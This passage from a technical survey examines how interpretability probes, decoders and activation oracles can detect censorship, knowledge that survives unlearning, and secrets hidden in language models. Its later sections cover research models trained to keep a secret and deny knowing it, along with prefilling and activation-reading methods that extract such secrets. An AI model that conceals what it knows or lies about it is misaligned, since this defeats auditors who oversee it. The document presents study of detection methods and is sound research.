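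The researchers compared the probe with two simpler methods. In one, the censored model judged its own answer, which the prompt presented as another model's. In the other, they asked the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased.

| Method | Qwen3 32B: untruthful answers flagged | Qwen3 32B: truthful answers flagged | Qwen3-VL 8B: untruthful answers flagged | Qwen3-VL 8B: truthful answers flagged |
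|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |
| Judging the answer as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Asking about its own last answer | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers passed. The probe scored 71.3 percent on Qwen3 32B, where false alarms were the main problem, and 82.7 percent on the 8B model. When the models judged their own answers, presented as another model's, they scored 86.3 percent (32B) and 83.2 percent (8B). The probe takes less compute to run, but it was less accurate on the larger model and no better on the smaller one.

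Even 82.7 percent may be an overestimate. The 8B model gave very few truthful answers, probably only a few dozen, so its false-alarm rate is uncertain. The researchers tried ten versions of the training instruction and every layer, but the best probe for each model reached an AUC of only about 0.55 on the development questions, barely above chance. The probe may also respond to style, since many censored answers read like official statements, with phrases about what the Chinese government "has always been committed to". A classifier that uses only the text of the answers would test this.

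As with P(True) on Llama 3 8B, much of the information that an answer is false appears in the output when the question changes, so finding it doesn't require access to the hidden states. But the question was whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive, so a model could reject an answer because it sounds like propaganda, even if it has no information about the facts the answer conceals.

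### Refusals, omissions and falsehoods

Counting refusals is a poor way to measure censorship, because readers can see a refusal immediately but can spot an omission or a falsehood only if they already know the facts. In Frank's test with 16 questions in Chinese, Qwen3 8B, released in April 2025, refused four. Two Qwen3.5 models released in February 2026 refused none, but their answers received the maximum score for following the Communist Party's line. A single AI judge gave those scores, and when it labelled 43 answers evasive on a related task, a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 labels. The shift away from refusals is more certain than the exact degree of bias, though 16 questions is a small sample.

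Comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer can reveal some omissions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for material that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but not in its answers on 646 sensitive topics. For some topics, DeepSeek's service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". This message may come from a filter outside the model, in which case it is not evidence of how training affected the model's knowledge.

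Whether a probe can tell these behaviours apart depends on what researchers trained it to detect, and a probe for sensitive topics cannot. Frank trained such probes on five political topics and tested them on a sixth. In eight models, the probe at the best layer classified 94 to 100 percent of the questions correctly, but the models behaved very differently despite these similar scores. Human reviewers judged 88 percent of GLM-4 9B's answers in Chinese to be accurate and none to be propaganda, while they judged 94 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's to be propaganda.

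A truthfulness probe could in principle separate false claims from true ones, but an omission contains no claim to evaluate, and an answer made up entirely of true statements can still leave out the massacre. Casademunt and colleagues' results can't show how well their probe handles each case, because their "untruthful" category includes both answers that contradict the facts and answers that merely omit most of them. Reporting the probe's scores separately for the two groups would be a simple improvement.

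A probe for the fact itself, such as the country where Li Hongzhi settled, could return the same value whether the model refuses to answer, omits the fact, denies it or states it. Comparing the probe's output with the text would separate whether the information is available from what the model does with it. Neither of the two main studies tested this. Shrivastava and Holtzman decoded answers that mostly have no true value, while Casademunt and colleagues had true facts but did not try to decode them.

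Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a probe for a relation, such as the country where an exile settled, on people the model discusses freely and testing it on people whose cases the model censors. They would need many censored cases, because a probe could get a few right by guessing the most common country. They should also test the probe on equally obscure exiles whom the model does not censor. If its accuracy were similar for both groups, the censorship would not have made the facts harder to decode.

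## What remains about an entity after unlearning

Unlike refusal training, unlearning is meant to remove information about a chosen target from a model, such as a private person, an author or the world of Harry Potter, while keeping everything else. Developers do this by further training or editing a finished model. People may request it because the training text contained their personal data, and publishers may request it because the text contained their books.

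Unlearning is judged against a model that never trained on the target. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as exact if the model's outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining would achieve this, but it costs too much for a large language model, so developers use approximate methods that adjust the existing model.

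When the target is a real person, researchers rarely have a comparison model that was never trained on that person. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about all the authors, then make it forget some of them. For reference, they fine-tune a second copy of the original model on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

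### How unlearning works

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the target text, which makes that text less probable. Because the loss can rise without limit, running the method for too long can wreck the model. Chen and colleagues prompted two unlearned models for the occupation of an invented author's father, who was a florist. The model trained to forget 1 percent of the invented authors output "Barber", and the one trained to forget 5 percent output a string of Ts. Gradient difference is a variant that also trains the model on text it should keep.

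Preference-style methods lower the probability of the target answer relative to what it was before unlearning. One of the most common, negative preference optimisation or NPO, minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]
$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer to forget, $P_\theta$ and $P_0$ are the model's probabilities during and before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the ratio approaches zero, so does the loss, and training changes the model less. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also rewards a made-up alternative answer.

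A third approach, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the hidden states for the target text away from their usual values at chosen layers while trying to preserve performance on other text. Some benchmarks also include training a model to reply "I don't know", which is a form of refusal training.

### Lost facts or lost retrieval

A model can stop giving an answer because the fact is gone or because it no longer retrieves the fact. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart by putting parts of the original model back. They write the output of each MLP as

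$$
M = m\,W_V
$$

The rows of $W_V$ are value vectors. They are fixed after training, and each promotes certain words. The numbers in $m$ are coefficients that the network computes for each input, and they set how much of each value vector the MLP adds to the hidden state.

The researchers used DPO and gradient difference to remove ten well-known concepts from each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They then restored the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention outputs, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the recovery:

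$$
\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(\text{restored}, \text{original})}{\text{MSE}(\text{unlearned}, \text{original})}
$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two models' output scores over the next 30 tokens. The knowledge recovery score (KRS) is 1 if the restored model behaves exactly like the original and 0 if it is no closer to the original than the unlearned model is.

Restoring the value vectors alone produced scores below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or above, and restoring both coefficients and attention outputs raised it above 0.9. That last test still used the unlearned model's value vectors, so unlearning must have left them almost intact. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods change how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing what it has stored.

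This conclusion depends on where the fact is stored. A value vector that promotes the word "Dumbledore" doesn't link him to Hogwarts. The coefficients make that link when a question mentions the school, and the restored coefficients came from the original model, which could answer the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model could still compute those coefficients itself.

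Later work gives better evidence for suppression. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measured how unlearning one set of authors shifts the hidden states, then used that shift to undo the unlearning of a different set. This recovered more than half of the lost performance in English. Because the shift came from other authors, it could not have supplied the missing facts. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearned models give less weight to the key words in a question, which also suggests a problem with retrieval. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that private details a model seems to have forgotten can remain readable from its output scores.

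### Whether earlier knowledge returns

A model never trained on the unlearned material would give whatever answer it had learned from the rest of its training. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested whether an unlearned model does the same, using 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They trained Llama 3 8B on passages containing false facts, such as the claim that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and then used unlearning to remove the influence of those passages. If unlearning worked perfectly, the original answers would come back.

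The original model got 65.8 percent of the facts right in the condition below, and training on the false passages reduced this to 45.7 percent. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the target text away from those it made before unlearning.

| Method | Accuracy on all facts | Correct answer returns | New wrong answer | False answer stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.3 | 21.3 | 66.3 | 12.4 |
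| KL | 42.0 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| NPO | 63.4 | 73.4 | 20.2 | 6.4 |

*Percentages. The last three columns cover facts that the original model got right and the corrupted model got wrong.*

All three methods removed most of the false answers, but only NPO brought back most of the true ones. NPO had no access to documents with the correct facts, so the model must have kept those facts throughout. Gradient ascent mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, yet it would have scored nearly as high as NPO on a test that checked only whether the false answer was gone.

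The recovery was probably easier than it would be in practice. The false passages damaged even answers about people they never mentioned, which suggests the model had partly learned to answer certain kinds of question wrongly. Rezaei and colleagues also confined the corruption and the unlearning to the same small set of added parameters. In a harder test, they put the names of five of the people into unrelated Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on those five fell from 67 to 31 percent, and no method raised it by more than two points.

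### Measuring residual knowledge

RESTOR relies on answers and output probabilities. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych proposed a measure based on hidden states in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (January 2026). They label each input $Y = 1$ if it belongs to the data to forget and $Y = 0$ if it belongs to the data to keep. They then run the input through both models and take the final hidden layer of the original (base) model, $B$, and of the unlearned model, $U$.

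The mutual information $I(Y;B)$ is the number of bits by which seeing $B$ reduces uncertainty about the label. Partial information decomposition splits what $B$ and $U$ jointly reveal into information found only in $B$, information found only in $U$, information that both contain, and information that appears only when they are combined. The first three parts satisfy

$$
I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I^{U}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}
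$$

Goel and colleagues call $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$ unlearned knowledge, because only the original model has it, and the shared part $I_{\cap}$ residual knowledge.

To estimate the shared part, they train two logistic regression probes together, $f_1$ on $B$ and $f_2$ on $U$. Both probes have to predict the label, and a penalty pushes them to give the same prediction for each input. The residual knowledge is then

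$$
I_{\cap} = H(Y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\right]
$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any hidden state, and the terms in brackets are the probes' average prediction losses. These simple probes can miss information, so the researchers treat the result as a lower bound.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the inputs belong to the data to forget, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A probe on the original model alone always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Its loss is $-\log_2 0.9$, or 0.15 bits, so $I(Y;B)$ is 0.85 bits. When the two probes have to agree, they give the correct label a probability of 0.7. Their loss is 0.51 bits, which leaves 0.49 bits of residual knowledge. The remaining 0.36 bits count as unlearned.

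Goel and colleagues applied the audit to Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion) on TOFU. They also used MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material. The TOFU results for Llama are below. Forget quality measures how closely the outputs match those of the retrained model.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
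|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

On Llama, forget quality and residual knowledge rank the methods almost identically, although the paper argues that forget quality overstates success. The two measures disagree more on Gemma, where RMU has a mediocre forget quality of 0.56 but the lowest residual knowledge, 0.07 bits. RMU's unlearning there looks less successful when judged by the model's outputs than by its hidden states.

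The absolute amounts in bits are hard to trust. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the original model and must therefore be the same for every method. For Llama, however, the sum rises from 0.63 with gradient ascent to 0.89 with RMU. The near-zero figure for the retrained model is also surprising. That model was trained on the authors to keep and has never seen the others, so a probe might be expected to tell familiar authors from unfamiliar ones. The ranking of the methods is more credible, since it is the same in all three model families.

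The audit also measures whether the hidden states reveal that an input belongs to the data the model was meant to forget, which is different from whether they contain a particular fact. A model could recognise that an author belongs to the forgotten group without retaining the titles of her books. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that future audits should examine specific attributes.

Residual knowledge helped predict how well later recovery attempts worked. It correlated with their success at 0.60 to 0.71 for attempts based on further training, and at 0.45 to 0.56 for attempts that changed the hidden states. A standard test for whether a text was in the training data did worse in every comparison, at 0.24 to 0.51. Correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 account for roughly 20 to 50 percent of the variation, so a low residual knowledge score is some evidence that recovery will work poorly, but far from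 a guarantee.

Goel and colleagues also use the probes to make an unlearned model decline to answer when both probes predict with high confidence that a question concerns forgotten data. This raised RMU's forget quality on Llama from 0.72 to 0.83 with little loss of general performance. But one probe reads the original model's hidden states, so the operator would have to keep running that model, which still contains the data they were supposed to delete.

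### Decoding the forgotten answers

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues looked for the facts themselves by training a decoder on each layer of unlearned models. Each decoder was a copy of the model's output matrix, trained on some of the forgotten questions and answers and tested on others. They used TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. One question from the news articles was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

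They also show mathematically how a fact can be present in the final hidden state and absent from the output. Let $W$ be the output matrix and $v$ a direction in the hidden state, and suppose that

$$
Wv = \lambda \mathbf{1}
$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Moving the hidden state along $v$ then raises every token's score by the same amount. The conversion from scores to probabilities depends only on differences between scores, so the output doesn't change at all. A model could therefore store any amount of information along $v$ without revealing it. The proof establishes that this can happen, while the decoders are the evidence that something similar does.

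Reisizadeh and colleagues report severe leakage from RMU when a decoder generates whole answers from the intermediate layers. This conflicts with more favourable results for RMU, including earlier tests with linear classifiers that found it robust. Goel and colleagues read only the final layer, which may explain part of the disagreement. The decoders also have an advantage because they train on answers from the forgotten data. If questions about the same author or article appear in both the training and test sets, a decoder could reuse names and dates it learned in training. Running the same decoder on a model retrained without the forgotten data would show how much this contributes.

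### Perturbing the target's name

Chen and colleagues' audit, published in May 2025, changes the hidden states and observes what the model then says. They take a question such as "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?" and make several copies with random noise added to the vectors for the name. At each layer $k$ they compute

$$
\delta_k = A_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{A}^{(i)}_k
$$

where $A_k$ is the activation for the original question and $\hat{A}^{(i)}_k$ is the activation for the $i$-th of the $n$ noisy copies. The difference should capture what the name contributes. They put it back into the model while it generates an answer, and check whether the answer improves.

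Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it contained. A Llama 2 model that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter scored 0.973 before unlearning and 0.568 after. The perturbation raised the score to 0.650, but changing the instructions in the prompt raised it to 0.779. On real public figures, the perturbation worked best on models unlearned with gradient ascent. With 30 people to forget, it raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0.274 to 0.538, while no prompt-based method exceeded 0.437. On TOFU, the perturbation made little difference in most cases.

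Some of these gains can't come from residual knowledge. After NPO supposedly removed ten public figures from Llama 3 8B, the model scored 0.868, higher than the original model's 0.794, and the perturbation raised its score to 0.930. Unlearning can't have added knowledge about these people. The score doesn't penalize extra words, so longer answers may explain the higher scores. Applying the perturbation to the original model and to one that never learned about the target would show how much the perturbation alone raises the score.

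One of Chen and colleagues' examples is more convincing than the averages. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, the unlearned model replied that there is no such character. But when asked who Albus Dumbledore is, it replied, without any intervention, that he is the headmaster of Hogwarts.

### Real entities and indirect questions

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), tested such indirect routes on 250 real people, places, organisations and works. They used models that accept both text and images, so they could ask about an entity by name or by photograph. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-8B did before and after NPO training on text alone.

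| Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target's facts, asked by name | 85.1 | 49.8 |
| The same facts, reworded | 82.0 | 55.6 |
| Two-step questions, asked by name | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Target's facts, asked with a photograph | 82.6 | 71.0 |
| Facts about related entities, asked by name | 82.3 | 67.4 |

*Percentage answered correctly.*

The model still answered half of the direct questions, so even the basic unlearning was incomplete. In one example, when the question named Taylor Swift, the unlearned model responded that it did not know exactly where she was born. When the question showed her picture instead, the model correctly answered West Reading, so the fact had clearly survived. Accuracy on related entities also fell by 15 points, so general damage may explain part of the drop on the targets.

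Two-step questions, which depend on an intermediate fact, need more careful interpretation. For example, if a model correctly names the country of someone's birthplace, it may have retained the birthplace itself, or only enough other information to predict the country.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) compares how often an unlearned model names a real person with how much probability it gives to words associated with that person. After unlearning with ReGLU, an earlier method, Llama 3.1 8B named the target in only 1.5 percent of answers but gave the associated words 13 times as much probability as before. Indirect questions then recovered the target 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the original model. The paper's own method, which weakens a person-specific direction in the hidden states, reduced that rate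 to 20 percent.

They use the probability of associated words as a proxy for the target's internal activation. But this probability comes from the output, so a probe might still decode facts about the person even when it is low. The 20 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a model that had never read about these people would guess who the questions meant.

### Why a probe needs a never-trained baseline

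In TOFU, the father of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was a florist. The author's name suggests that he is male and that his family is from Kuwait. A probe for his gender or nationality would therefore probably succeed even on a model that had never read about him, so its success on an unlearned model would not show that the model had retained anything about him. His father's occupation is a much better test, because the name gives no clue to it.

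A probe can also infer a deleted fact from other facts about the person. In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, people always worked in the city of their employer's headquarters. If unlearning removed only the employer, a probe could often infer it from the city. Removing every fact that allows such an inference would delete much more than the person asked for.

Comparison with a never-trained model accounts for both problems. If $s$ is the probe's accuracy on each model, the share of the original signal that remains is

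$$
\frac{s_{\text{unlearned}} - s_{\text{never}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{never}}}
$$

Suppose a probe scores 90 percent on the original model, 70 percent on the unlearned one and 60 percent on one that never trained on the target. Only a third of what the training data added remains after unlearning (10 of 30 points), though the 70 percent score alone would suggest that most of the information survived.

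Results from image classifiers show how much the comparison with a retrained network matters. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) made networks forget one of ten kinds of object and then trained linear probes with the original labels. After unlearning by three methods, the probes still identified the forgotten kind in 70 to 83 percent of its images, compared with 45.1 percent on a network retrained without those images. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), the forgotten kind was also linearly separable in the retrained network. Training on other objects can evidently give a network features that distinguish the missing one, and the probe learns from its labels which features to use.

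The retrained baseline also has to go through every later step of the audit. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which are vectors trained on triples instead of text, and found that even the retrained baseline recovered some of the forgotten facts after further training on data that contained none of them. An auditor who trains an unlearned model further and sees facts return should therefore give the baseline the same training before blaming the unlearning method.

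For a real person in a large model, such a reference probably doesn't exist. An auditor could instead test the probe on people who resemble the target in name and background but are absent from the model's training data, because they are either invented or too recent. This only approximates the baseline, and it works better for a large group of deletion requests than for one person, because a single correct guess could be luck.

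### What an audit can establish

A clean audit means that certain tests found nothing. A regulator should ask how reliably the same tests find the facts in the original model, whether they covered reversed questions, photographs and intermediate layers, and whether the developer trained against them. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method that minimises what their decoders can extract. This may well remove more information, but passing a test that uses the same type of decoder is then weak evidence of removal. When they trained the unlearned models further on a few of the forgotten news articles, their method's score for recovered knowledge was 19 percent lower than that of an earlier method designed to resist such training. This is a much smaller gain than "genuine erasure" would suggest.

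A positive audit with a proper baseline is evidence that training on the person's data left a trace and that unlearning didn't remove it. Without a baseline, the result might reflect only what the person's name gives away. Even with one, the audit doesn't show that anyone could exploit the trace. *RULER* (2026) found significant traces in classifiers that had passed every output test, but for models trained on tabular data it found no risk that someone who saw only the outputs could exploit the traces. The risk was greater where a system exposes its internal vectors, for example through a search service, because in face recognition the traces could help to re-identify people. Whether a trace that only a probe can detect counts as personal data is a legal question.

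Most of these audits require access to the model's hidden states, so a regulator would need the developer's cooperation. Goel and colleagues' version also requires the original model, so the developer would have to keep a copy that still contains the data, at least until the audit is over.

A data subject usually has access only to the chat interface. If the model outputs a hard-to-guess detail about them, such as an old address, and neither the question nor a web search supplied it, they can reasonably conclude that the deletion failed. They can conclude very little from a refusal or a wrong answer, because a model that suppresses their address can give the same reply as one that never learned it.

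## Reading a concealed fact from activations

A probe is useful only for a fact that someone already suspects. To train one for birthplaces, a researcher has to choose that relation and collect the names of people whose birthplaces are known. An auditor looking for something a model conceals may not know which relation to test and may have no labelled examples. The auditor could train a probe for every attribute they can think of, but the concealed fact may concern an attribute they missed, and false alarms would add up. If each of 1,000 probes gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, the auditor should expect about ten false alarms.

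Some methods try to draw out what a model knows using no labels, or labels only for easy cases. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods against three realistic difficulties, and none reliably performed well. To measure progress in recovering concealed facts, researchers need models whose secrets they know but the auditor doesn't.

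### Three families of secret-keeping models

In October 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, released three families of secret-keeping models.

| Family | What the model knows | How it uses this | What the auditor has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word (Gemma 2 9B) | A word such as "gold" | It gives hints about the word but never writes it | The word, in one guess |
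| Encoded instruction (Llama 3.3 70B) | An instruction in the prompt, in an encoding called Base64, such as to reply in Polish | It follows the instruction but never reveals it | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User's gender (Gemma 2 9B) | Whether the user is a man or a woman | It fits its advice to that gender | Man or woman, in one guess |

The third family of models comes closest to concealing a fact about an entity. Its training data had 500 examples of users asking about matters such as health guidelines, with replies that all suit a woman or, in a second version, all suit a man. No example states the user's gender, so the model has to infer it from what the replies have in common. Further examples train the model to deny knowing it. If a user asks in confidence what their gender is, the model replies that it has no information.

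To check that the models had learned their secrets, Cywiński and colleagues gave them tasks that depend on those secrets, such as two-option questions whose right answer differs for men and women. The trained models did about as well as the original models with the secret in their prompt.

### How the benchmark scores an audit

A smaller language model acts as the auditor. It sees one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one elicitation method, then guesses the secret. The researchers score the method by the auditor's success rate and compare that with its success rate when it sees only the exchange. For the encoded instruction, GPT-4 rates how close each of the auditor's five guesses is to the real instruction, and only the highest rating counts. The auditor in this setting is Llama 3.1 8B, which can't read the instruction directly because it can't decode Base64.

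The researchers tell the auditor what type of secret to look for. If the auditor knows that the secret is the user's gender, it has only two answers to choose from, and a random guess is right half the time. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method reveals the value of a known attribute, and a high score doesn't show that the method would uncover a secret nobody suspected.

Black-box methods use only the model's input and output text, while white-box methods read its activations, for example with the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder.

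When prompts directly pressed the model to reveal its secret, the best methods were black-box ones based on prefilling, in which the model continues text that someone else has started for it. With prefilling, the auditor found the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90 percent of the time. White-box methods also did better in both settings than giving the auditor the exchange alone, but by a smaller margin. All the methods did badly on the secret word, though prefilling still did best.

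An earlier draft of the paper made the white-box methods look more effective. The researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces in the activations and made the word unrealistically easy to read. In the current version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data. Benchmarks of this type can easily overstate how well reading activations works.

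White-box methods have a disadvantage on direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations at that moment may not contain the fact. On ordinary requests, where a good reply depends on the secret, information from the activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, because the original model could already decode a little Base64. An auditor who can read activations should therefore do so while the model works on a task that requires the fact, as well as when the model denies knowing the fact.

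### Activation Oracles

The logit lens gives an auditor a list of words to interpret. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) presented activation verbalisers that answer questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" about the activations of the model under study (the target). Each oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of additional trained weights.

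To use an oracle, the researchers run the target on a prompt and save the activation vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from one layer. They then give the oracle a separate prompt that contains the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question. At an early layer, they change the oracle's own hidden state $h_i$ at each placeholder to

$$
h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}
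$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of the target's activation but rescales it to the length of the oracle's own state, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without further adjustment. The oracle then answers the question in ordinary text.

The training set has about a million examples of three types. In the first, the target has received an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the assistant behaves. The second consists of yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. All the activations come from the target before anyone gives it a secret. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter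 model took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracles could nevertheless read secrets that later fine-tuning had put into a model. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent. It also beat the earlier white-box methods at identifying the user's gender. In two of the three settings, it matched or exceeded the best black-box method. It needed only one question, whereas the earlier methods used pipelines tuned to each secret.

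The researchers wrote two versions of the question for each type of secret and used the one that worked better on separate prompts with known answers. An auditor facing an unknown secret can't choose a question this way.

### Whether the verbaliser reads or guesses

A verbaliser is a language model with extensive knowledge of its own. If it recognises from the activations that the text mentions the United States, it can use that knowledge to name the dollar as the currency without finding any trace of the dollar in the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which first appeared in September 2025, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier verbalisers went beyond such inferences and conveyed privileged information, meaning information that an observer can get from a model's internal states but not from its text.

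The first test covered six relations that earlier studies had used to demonstrate verbalisers, such as a country's currency and an athlete's sport. A trained verbaliser reading the activations of Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 percent of the questions correctly. The ordinary Llama model, given the original text and no activations, also scored 64 percent. With Ministral 8B, the score was 68 percent from the text alone and 61 percent from the activations. These relations therefore can't show whether a verbaliser reads facts stored in the target model.

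Li and colleagues then tried to recover the input text from the activations with a separate model, a process called inversion, and asked an ordinary Llama model to answer from the recovered text. On average, the Llama model did as well as the verbaliser that read the activations directly. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by effectively reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge, though the experiment does not show that verbalisers do this.

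To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. The verbaliser had no access to the biographies. In one version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit what someone might guess from the person's name. A second version shuffles the attributes between people, and a third uses invented words for both names and attributes.

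| What the target learned | Trained verbaliser | Ordinary model, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 32.7 | 15.2 |
| Shuffled attributes | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Invented words | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage correct for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the six attributes.*

Most of the verbaliser's success disappeared when the name no longer gave a clue to the answer. When it read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, as if it were guessing from the name. The result for invented words is harder to interpret because the verbaliser would have to spell out strings it had never encountered, so it could fail even if it extracted quite a lot from the activations.

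In a final experiment, the verbaliser had learned the invented facts but the target hadn't. A verbaliser that reports only what the target has learned should have scored zero. The trained verbaliser got 12 to 45 percent right, depending on the attribute. It averaged about 27 percent, no lower than the 24 percent it reached when the target had learned the facts too. Guessing would account for some of the correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, a correct answer from this verbaliser was almost no evidence of whether the target had learned the fact.

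### Evidence that some answers come from the activations

Karvonen and colleagues responded to these findings by testing their oracles on their own version of the shuffled test. They fine-tuned models on 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence stating the person's name. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with all three types of training data. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 percent.

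Often only three to five people in the dataset shared the same value, so the 5 percent is about what guessing would achieve. The oracle had never been trained on these people, and the shuffling had removed the clues in their names, so the improvement must come from the activations. Still, the oracle is wrong six times out of seven, so it is of little use for any one fact.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the target models. They answered more than 80 percent of open questions about the invented people correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared in yes-or-no questions. In Davidson and colleagues' earlier work with invented facts, by contrast, models could judge answers before they could supply them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not encode the facts robustly. On a related dataset from Li and colleagues, a linear probe also reached only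 about 25 percent.

The secret-word task gives clearer evidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave four oracles the activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt, taken before the target had written any hints. Without those activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. The prompt doesn't contain the secret word, so reconstructing the prompt wouldn't reveal it.

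The researchers also compared two ways of getting an answer from the oracle. They either let it write one freely or computed the probability it gave to each of the 20 candidate words and took the most probable word.

| Oracle | Written answer | Best of 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.3 | 55.0 |

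*Percentage of 6,000 samples per oracle with the right word.*

The verbaliser therefore also has a gap between its output probabilities and its stated answers. When its written answer was wrong, it was usually a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right one. Ranking only the candidate answers excludes these generic words, much as P(True) recovered facts that Llama 3 8B didn't generate. But the auditor has to supply the candidates, and can't do so when looking for a fact they don't already suspect.

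An auditor without a list can ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. With 20 samples, the rate of agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.89. The oracle's stated confidence did not reliably separate them, with an AUC of 0.40 to 0.53. Gemma 2 9B reported 100 percent confidence almost every time.

These tests are also easier than an audit because the researchers could check which layer gave the most correct answers and read that one. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6 percent halfway through the network and 41 percent three-quarters of the way through. An auditor who read only the middle layer might wrongly conclude that the model had no secret.

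Results outside the benchmark are less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to check and confidently made up details when pushed to be specific. Paraphrasing text near the activation could explain many of the oracles' apparent successes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changed the training data to include text the target model had written and questions that can't be answered by reconstructing the text. This reduced vague and invented answers only modestly.

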